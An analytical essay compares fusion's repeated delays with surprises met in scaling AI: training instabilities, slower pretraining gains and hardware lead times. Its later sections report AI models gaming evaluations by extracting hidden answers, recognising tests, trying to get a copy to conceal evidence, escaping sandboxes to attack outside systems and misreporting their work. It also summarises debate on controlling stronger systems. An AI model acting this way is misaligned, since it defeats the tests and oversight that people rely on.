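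More funding might have shortened the recovery. The next machine in the 1976 plan was an ignition test reactor. If American engineers had designed it in the late 1970s, they would have used the confinement rules that L-mode later overturned, and it would probably have been too small to ignite. A well-funded programme would have learned this from a real machine in the 1980s and could have built a larger one in the 1990s, whereas the actual programme had to wait for ITER.

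### ITER's dates

ITER has had more published schedules than any other fusion machine. The dates for 1992 come from Cordey and colleagues, the one for 2006 from IFP, and the rest from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

| Date of forecast | First plasma | Deuterium and tritium | What had happened since the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
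| 1992 | 2005 | 2008 | |
| 2006 | 2016 | not given | US withdrawal, smaller design, dispute over the site |
| 2011 and 2012 | 2019, then 2020 | not given | Construction delays |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | Critical report on the management |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | Covid, faulty parts, a regulator's halt |

The last two dates in the first-plasma column describe different goals. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the first plasma planned for 2025 was to be a brief test at 100,000 amperes before workers continued assembling the machine. The plasma planned for 2034 is to begin a research phase that reaches the full 15 million amperes. The dates for deuterium and tritium are easier to compare. They slipped by four years between the 2016 and 2024 plans, much less than the decade in the headline, and by 31 years over the 32 years from 1992 to 2024.

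Almost all the reasons ITER's staff give for the delay are about construction. Alain Becoulet, presenting the 2024 schedule on ITER's behalf, listed late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), by ITER's director-general, describes the repairs. The edges of the steel sectors that form the vacuum vessel were the wrong shape for welding, so workers built them up with new metal by hand, then milled them to size. The cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which protect the cold magnets from heat, had corroded and cracked, so workers replaced all the pipes. Assembly restarted in September 2024.

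Some of the time went into making things that industry had never made in such quantities. ITER's strongest magnets use niobium-tin superconducting strand. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of it a year, and ITER's suppliers made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. Producing all the magnets took 17 years and involved six of ITER's seven members.

The members' division of the work slowed it down. Michel Claessens, who has studied the project, said that every country insisted on making critical components, which produced a poor division of labour. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian report based on The Economist, quotes him and gives the example of the exhaust system, which Russia, Japan and Europe are each building a part of. The independent report of 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul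 of its management.

Plasma physics influenced the 2024 plan. Because of it, ITER will start with a temporary wall, and the final, water-cooled wall will have thicker armour where runaway electrons might pierce it and cause a leak. The change from beryllium to tungsten also forced designers to redesign every type of wall panel, since factories had already made more than half of the blocks that hold them. Barabaschi does not name any of this as a cause of the delay, and disruptions were hardly a surprise by then.

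Plasma surprises are a convincing indirect explanation for the delay since 1951, but less so for the delay since the 1970s. Poor confinement requires a large machine, a large machine costs more than one country wants to pay, and seven partners work slowly. In 1951, Spitzer based his calculations on a tube 50 centimetres in radius, and ITER's is four times as wide. But Post's rule of 1971 already implied a radius of about 2 metres for ignition, so forecasters of the 1970s could have expected a machine of ITER's size, though they did not expect it to take half a century.

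ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the new plan's schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025. At the end of July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the machine's core almost six months early, and they expected to install the last in about a year. This is encouraging, but the start of operation is still eight years away, and the hard work of connecting and testing the whole machine has not begun.

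### Steady progress or slow progress?

The long delay need not mean that research went badly. In *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, an essay published by Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) describe about 70 years of "fairly steady progress" and say that in most fields such progress would have solved the problem decades ago. They argue that fusion is different because it is extremely hard and delivers its main product only at the end.

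The triple product supports them for part of the period. According to figures from Cordey and colleagues, its best value rose 6,000-fold between 1971 and 1991, doubling about every 19 months. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Brian Potter, who wrote IFP's history, thinks the comparison with chips is misleading. Chips already worked while they were improving, but fusion power does not work yet, and technologies at that stage normally improve far faster. Edison's lamp of 1879 burned for 14.5 hours, and by 1880 some of his lamps lasted almost 1,400. Marconi could send a radio signal about 30 feet in 1894 and across the Atlantic, 370,000 times as far, in 1901. Fission reactors went from half a watt in 1942 to ten million watts in 1954. Potter writes that a machine that barely works will still barely work after its performance doubles, so backers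 rarely keep funding a technology that improves as slowly as fusion has.

Potter's fission example is weaker than it looks because the Chicago pile's chain reaction already sustained itself, which is the equivalent of ignition in fusion. The 20-million-fold increase came after that hard threshold. A fairer comparison would run from the discovery of fission to the first chain reaction, which took four years. That is still very fast, and it fits Potter's explanation that nuclei split readily under the right conditions while a hot plasma is very hard to produce and control. Potter also concedes that fusion looks better if progress is measured from when scientists first began to understand the phenomenon. Marconi needed only a few years because others had studied electricity for decades, while fusion researchers had to develop plasma physics as they went.

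The word "steady" fits recent decades less well. IFP notes that the gains had tapered off by the early 2000s, and Fusion for Energy still credits JT-60U, which Japan has since replaced, with the highest triple product of any magnetic fusion machine. Pulses have become much longer. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds in 2025, but at far lower fusion performance.

Experimenters ran into L-mode in the 1980s, but the triple product kept rising quickly through the decade, so the surprise slowed them without stopping them. The gains levelled off when governments stopped building larger machines.

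### Which cause fits each period

The evidence favours plasma surprises as the main cause of delay from 1951 to 1968. American fusion spending grew quickly in the 1950s, and Princeton's Model C began operating in 1961, the year Spitzer had planned, but plasma leaked out of it. Spending stagnated in the 1960s, but this was more an effect of the disappointing results than a cause.

Forecast dates for fusion power moved earlier between 1968 and 1978, again because of how the plasma behaved, this time T-3's good confinement. The oil crisis then provided the money for larger machines. The new dates relied on a confinement rule that nobody had tested with strong heating, so part of the later slip came from this optimism.

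For 1978 to 1997, plasma surprises are the best explanation for the missed breakeven, but the budget better explains why there was no demonstration plant by 2000, since the United States never built the engineering device that had to come first. L-mode would probably have delayed that plant by some years even with full funding, but nobody can say how many.

Since 1998, politics, engineering and management have caused most of the delay. After redesigning ITER to cut its cost, the partners argued over a site, shipped faulty parts and published schedules they could not meet.

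Past forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay plasma surprises explain. Bhabha expected electricity in 1975, the American Act of 1980 called for a demonstration plant by 2000, and Temming's optimistic forecasters of 2018 said 2040. The date slipped by 25 years before 1980 and by 40 afterwards. If plasma surprises caused all of the first slip, they explain a little over a third of the total. That is a generous estimate, since Bhabha had also ignored the engineering problems that made Teller so cautious. If L-mode added another ten years, which is a guess, the share rises to about half.

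The problems that engineers still expect have hardly added to the delay, because no machine has reached them yet. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour other kinds of fusion, calculate in *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) that a plant producing a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so the plant would have to make its own from lithium while also capturing the energy of its neutrons. Rafelski and Steinmetz consider this harder than scaling up today's experiments. Holdren, who supports fusion research, thinks the problems beyond breakeven are "not much easier" than breakeven itself.

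Plasma surprises have also been rare since 1998 partly because there have been few opportunities for them. Since TFTR shut down, nobody has switched on a magnetic machine designed to reach a higher Q than JET's. Wendelstein 7-X, which took a new kind of magnetic field to a large scale, did produce a surprise.

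## Difficulties that appeared only as AI systems grew

AI developers train new systems every few months, so they have had many more chances to be surprised than fusion researchers, who wait much longer for each new machine. Developers can forecast a larger system's average prediction error quite accurately, but most of the surprises concerned other properties.

### What neural scaling laws predict

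A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This error is measured by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

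In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls along smooth curves as developers add parameters, text and computing. They recommended spending most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind tested this with more training text and arrived at a different formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that remains however large N and D become. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N times D.

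DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group built Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text, using about the same amount of computing. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the large models of 2020 and 2021 were too big for their data.

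According to the formula, more computing brings steady but small gains. Ten times Chinchilla's computing, split evenly between model size and training data, lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent.

Such forecasts can work. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes the training of a 129-billion-parameter model by Marin, a project that develops language models in public. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run started, and according to a short summary of the post, the final loss was lower. But a scaling law does not predict whether a run will stay stable, which tasks the model will do well, or whether it will follow its instructions.

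### Why large training runs become unstable

After each batch of text, the training program calculates the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the parameters that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. If the move is too large for how steeply the loss changes nearby, it overshoots.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of only two parameters, w₁ and w₂, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero along a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², and each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by about 1 − (learning rate × curvature). With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature at w₁ = w₂ = 1 is 2, so each step leaves 80 per cent of the distance. At w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.2, the curvature is about 25 and the factor is −1.5, so a step carries the parameters to the other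 side of the valley, 1.5 times as far from the floor, and the loss rises sharply.

Large runs show similar jumps, called loss spikes. Google's 2022 model PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, had about 20 of them during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of text that had set it off. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) reports unexpected spikes and divergence in the training of GLM-130B, a Chinese model with 130 billion parameters. Nobody has settled whether spikes in large runs come from the valley mechanism, and several other causes can produce them.

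Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, asked whether these failures occur only in large models. They studied one that Google researchers had encountered in an image model with 22 billion parameters. A transformer, the standard design for language models, calculates scores for how much each token should draw on the others, then converts them into weights that add up to one. If the scores become very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and the model stops learning. The remedy, often called QK-norm, rescales the quantities used to calculate the scores.

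The same failure appeared in small models when the group raised the learning rate, and the same fix worked. Without the fix, training failed at lower learning rates as the models grew, so a learning rate that worked for a small model can be too high for a larger one.

The group also predicted a failure in a larger model. Every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest scores in smaller models and calculated that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with scores close to the predicted value.

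They then looked for problems that nobody had reported. The gradients, which determine how the program adjusts the parameters, shrank as models grew and were approaching 10⁻⁸, a constant that the usual training method adds to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients fall below that constant, the adjustments become too small. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the model with 4.8 billion parameters.

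These results show that researchers can study some problems of scale with little compute. However, the two failures reproduced here had first appeared in large models, so the researchers already knew what to measure. They also studied slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that interrupted PaLM's training.

### A recipe that worked at 8 billion parameters

Two years later, the Marin team ran into the score problem anyway. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model using the recipe that had kept its 8-billion-parameter model stable. Marin reports that the larger model had many more spikes from the start but recovered from each one. Outside experts disagreed about how serious the spikes were, and some told the team that the run was doomed.

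The team began limiting the size of the gradients after 56,400 steps and the size of the parameter updates after 72,200. It also made the program skip suspicious steps. These measures softened the spikes, but by step 80,000 the team could no longer prevent them. It tried rebuilding the internal state of the training method, then replacing the method itself, but the spikes returned within a few thousand steps each time.

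Finally the team added QK-norm and continued training from the existing parameters. The model recovered in about 10 billion of the run's 6.4 trillion tokens, and the spikes stopped. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) calls the episode part of "a long summer".

Others had predicted this problem and published a fix. Marin's developers had considered using QK-norm, but they admit to "some hubris" after their success with the smaller model. A trial run with 70 billion parameters had also been stable without QK-norm, and Meta seems to have trained even larger Llama 3 models without it. Size raised the risk, but whether the run failed depended on the learning rate and other settings.

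### Spikes in newer models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, allows a comparison across model sizes because the developers tested every run for spikes in the same way. When a spike did serious damage, they rolled the run back to an older saved copy.

| Parameters (billions) | Steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
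| 7 | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 (4 to 5 active) | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 (23 active) | 450,000 | 40 | 8.9 |

The last two models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they take less computation to run. The largest model was the least stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model was less stable than models four or five times its size. Four of the models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves nearly coincided after the developers scaled them to the same final value. The 7-billion-parameter model was one of the four, so a model can have a predictable loss curve and still be unstable during training.

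Spikes came with almost no warning. The size of the gradient gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and by then the spike may already have begun. The developers had planned for this by saving a copy about every 250 steps and using a program to monitor the loss. Near step 200,500 of the largest run's first phase, the program restarted from the same saved copy more than forty times, and the run got past the trouble only after the engineers went back to an earlier copy. Still, the largest model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 2 per cent of that phase.

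Some failures take much longer to appear. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) describe "time-bomb" spikes in runs that look healthy for most of training. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as much text as the 2022 formula gives for a model that size. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss until late in training, when the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered.

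They traced the cause to the last layer of the model, which gives each possible next token a score. Only differences between these scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The usual training method slowly pushes their average away from zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but developers save memory by storing numbers in 16 bits. The common 16-bit format can distinguish 1 from 1.01, but between 128 and 256 it stores only whole numbers. Scores of 200 and 200.4 both become 200, although the second token should be about 1.5 times as likely as the first.

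Lower precision made the failure happen earlier, and calculating the last layer in 32 bits prevented it in the tested runs. Changing the training method for that layer alone also prevented it. These experiments used small models and deliberately high learning rates, so they do not show how often large runs fail this way. But developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the 2022 recommendation. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 240 in the time-bomb experiment.

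New designs can also fail after promising small tests. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found three changes to the transformer that passed at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion. One of them, HybridNorm, failed between training steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three repeats, and its gradients looked normal until then. Theorists had described the underlying weakness in 2020. Another was hyper-connections, a richer way of passing information between layers. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reproduces earlier measurements showing that hyper-connections are unstable at 27 billion parameters. *mHC* (2025) introduced a constrained version that kept most of its advantage as models grew from 3 to 27 billion parameters.

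Careful tuning can keep training stable as models get deeper. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tuned settings on a small model and applied them to models of up to 20 layers. Training was at least as stable in the deeper models as in the shallow ones. Depth seems to matter in chemistry models too, since *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reported no spikes in those with fewer than 10 layers.

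The first teams that trained very large models ran into instability they had not expected, because small runs with the same settings had not become unstable. Developers usually notice instability within minutes or hours, except for time bombs, and the damage is mostly wasted computing. None of these reports describes a delay of more than a few months.

### Why pretraining gains slowed

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a huge amount of text, and post-training then improves it on particular tasks. Scaling laws describe pretraining. Until 2024, each full generation of OpenAI's flagship models used about 100 times as much computing as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

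GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed as a product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, breaking the pattern of growth.

The available evidence suggests that pretraining was still improving models as expected, despite headlines declaring that scaling was dead. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining. GPT-4.5, with ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. But the predicted improvement was modest, and developers had found a cheaper way to get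 more.

The cheaper way was reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts problems and the program rewards good answers. Around September 2024, researchers used it to build "reasoning models" that work through a problem before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, and the new methods would match its performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch stresses that these figures are rough and leave out the cost of experiments, which was rising.

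According to Epoch, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because nobody yet knew how to use them at that scale. Post-training needs many trial runs and carefully made problems, and each trial costs more on a larger model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

The engineering had also become harder. In notes collected under the title *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says the company had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several computer clusters because no single one was big enough. He expected the next tenfold increase to depend on tolerating hardware faults.

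*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post written before GPT-5 appeared, predicted that limits on land, energy and construction would slow the growth of training. Growth slowed one model earlier than the post predicted, mainly because OpenAI had a better use for its computers. The 2022 formula implied diminishing returns, but it could not be used to predict how much a slightly lower loss would help a programmer.

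It is hard to tell how much delay this caused. Many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and it arrived 21 months later. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it. But part of the wait was ordinary development, and the change of method gave OpenAI a better model with less computing.

The savings could not continue for long. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase the computing used for post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pretraining's computing, it catches up in eight months, and after that each further increase takes as much computing as scaling the whole run. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more computing than GPT-4.5.

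### How long hardware takes to build

More computing requires more chips, buildings and power plants. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates how long a company waits between deciding on a project and using it.

| What the company has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
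| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Epoch estimated OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030. But if each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, it would reach that level in about 2035. Investors are unlikely to pay for everything at once, so they wait to see what each stage earns, and each stage takes longer than the one before.

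The five-year slip is a projection, and it is sensitive to the assumed increase in lead time. Near the end of the same analysis, Epoch puts that increase at eight months instead of a year and allows that it might be only four. Builders can also beat the typical one to two years, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. And laboratories can keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by devoting more of their existing computers to them.

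Anyone planning a data centre can look up lead times, so they are not a hidden obstacle. They would slow AI gradually, and forecasters can allow for them.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. The method worked for earlier systems, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it gave an estimate of 162 minutes with a wide range, from 75 to 350 minutes.

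In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. METR had caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it built its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

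| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. How METR counts cheating attempts matters so much because only a few of the tasks are long, and those largely determine the estimate for a strong model. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule would place the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

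Neither extreme is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly without the cheat. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

METR had foreseen cheating and already had a rule for it. The rule was good enough while cheating was rare, but it became the largest source of uncertainty once cheating was common. METR noticed this during the evaluation and lost a usable measurement, but not time.

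### Models that recognise a test

A measurement can also mislead without any cheating if a model behaves differently when tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and his colleagues asked several models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

The same year, Bronson Schoen and his colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained models not to break rules secretly. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to remove this suspicion, secret rule-breaking increased. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

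METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation. The studies use different tests, so together they do not measure a trend, but testers can no longer assume that a capable model will mistake a test for real work.

METR found the model's record of open misbehaviour fairly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents and had avoided training the model in ways that would teach it to hide its reasoning. If OpenAI could catch cheating, it could probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with a cleaner record, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the text, and it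 warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### OpenAI's training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had expected the models to attack things inside the test but not to get out.

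The following month, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, attributes the pause to security risks in Astra, OpenAI's next model.

In September a model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, the company used AI agents to look for ways out of its own research environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI repaired them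 and now trains its most advanced models without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said that it had got worse in two respects, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) identifies these as staying within its authorised scope and accurately telling the user what kind of work it had done.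 The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the decision to a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had planned the earlier version for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an updated Astra. The training pauses totalled 25 days. These delays are short, but the risks are not shrinking. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI.

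Only some of these difficulties resulted from growth. A more capable agent can find weaknesses that a weaker one would miss, so the same test environment became less safe as the models improved. GPT-6.1 Astra's regressions may have had nothing to do with its size. OpenAI found them before release, but took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents.

### Will safety methods still work on stronger systems?

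Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long argued for stopping the development of superhuman AI. A central argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that developers can safely test a method of controlling AI only on systems too weak to do irreparable harm if the method fails. The method then has to work on a system strong enough to escape control, which differs from every system they tested. If it fails then, nobody can try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

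The cases above support part of this argument. Marin's recipe worked at 8 billion parameters and failed at 32 billion. METR's rule for cheating was adequate until a more capable model cheated often, and OpenAI's isolated environments contained its agents until they became good enough to get out. Each time, people had reasonable evidence from weaker systems that did not apply to stronger ones.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on making AI follow human intentions since the 2010s, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that the first attempt with a sufficiently dangerous system has to succeed, but argued that researchers can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures, for example by deliberately causing a failure in a weak system, studying it and testing remedies many times.

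The work on training instability illustrates what he meant. Wortsman and his colleagues reproduced a large-model failure in small models, found the quantity that predicted it and correctly forecast when it would appear in a larger model. QK-norm then worked at both scales. But they knew which failure to look for and could see it in the rising loss. Engineers who missed the warning could go back to a saved copy of the model.

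The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether dangerous behaviour in a strong system would be as visible as a loss spike, and whether people could still undo it. OpenAI's own tests of its agents provide some evidence that it would be visible. In the tests before training resumed, the agents found ways out of the research environments, but the company says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR thinks a test before release cannot show whether a model behaves well or has learned to avoid being caught, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

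## Where the comparison between fusion and AI holds and where it fails

People who argue about when AI will match humans often mention fusion, usually because its predicted dates kept slipping. Most of them say little about why the dates slipped, and hardly anyone has used the unexpected plasma behavior as a precedent for AI.

### What others have compared

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people, is at least as far off as commercial fusion. The contributor said that physicists fully understood the laws behind a fusion reactor and agreed that ITER's design would work, and that governments were spending tens of billions of dollars on it. The contributor added that AI researchers did not agree on what makes a system intelligent, that most doubted existing designs would produce AGI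 at any size, and that their largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars.

Other readers objected. One said that ITER's budget should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips, not with the cost of a single training run. Another pointed out that uncontrolled fusion had been fairly easy to achieve, and that AGI might resemble a bomb more than a reactor because nobody would need to keep it going. A third recalled a German plan from the 1930s for railways with a three-metre gauge, which needed no new technology but was never carried out.

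The point about money is out of date, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had over $15 billion in computing equipment. The history of fusion contradicts the point about physical laws. In 1951 Spitzer knew the laws that govern charged particles in a magnetic field but still could not calculate how fast a plasma would leak.

*Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) finds that fusion companies cooperate while AI companies race, even though both fields have about ten major players and need around a billion dollars to build something impressive. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, sells its superconducting tape to other fusion companies. Heninger, who worked in the fusion industry before turning to AI policy, traces this culture partly to Artsimovich's invitation to the British laser team. He thinks the AI industry could have chosen a less competitive culture. Some readers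 replied that winning matters more in AI because the first company to build a strong system could use it to build the next one.

Racing affects how quickly a field learns about its obstacles. The British team published its T-3 measurements within months. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it in case it helped other developers. If one company ran into a serious obstacle, its rivals might have to discover it for themselves.

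The one comparison that relies on instabilities is a personal blog post, *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025). It describes how Arthur Kantrowitz tried magnetic fusion in 1939, returned to it in the late 1950s and gave up in 1963 because he saw no way past what he called second-order instabilities. When he asked Marshall Rosenbluth about them, he was told that researchers would deal with them after the first-order ones. Kantrowitz found this unreasonable, since they would reach the second-order ones eventually. The post argues that AI has its own second-order instabilities, such as invented facts and the errors that spread when models train on other models' output.

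The post wrongly blames sawteeth for preventing fusion from starting until recently. Sawteeth only flatten the temperature at the plasma's centre, and TFTR and JET produced megawatts of fusion power in the 1990s. Later progress has also undermined the post's claim that larger AI models had stopped getting better. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. Kantrowitz was right, though, that solving one problem can bring researchers to a harder one. Rosenbluth did not ignore the slower instabilities, since he helped work out the tearing mode in the same year that Kantrowitz quit.

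### Extrapolated trends and misleading measurements

The triple product grew smoothly for thirty years, doubling every 1.8 years according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), written by a plasma physicist. It then flattened out because there was no larger machine. If the growth had continued at the same rate, a commercial reactor would have started up in about 2005.

AI forecasters extrapolate in much the same way. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. It calls such a system an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version of their method. They take the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers and assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

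doubling time × log₂[(u at the goal − 1) / (u today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed that the speed-up u would be 2 in August 2026 and 20 at the goal, and that u − 1 would double every 5 months. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. But a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. Like ITER's predicted confinement, the date depends on a rule that nobody has tested near the goal.

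Measurements can be misleading in AI, as they were in fusion. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

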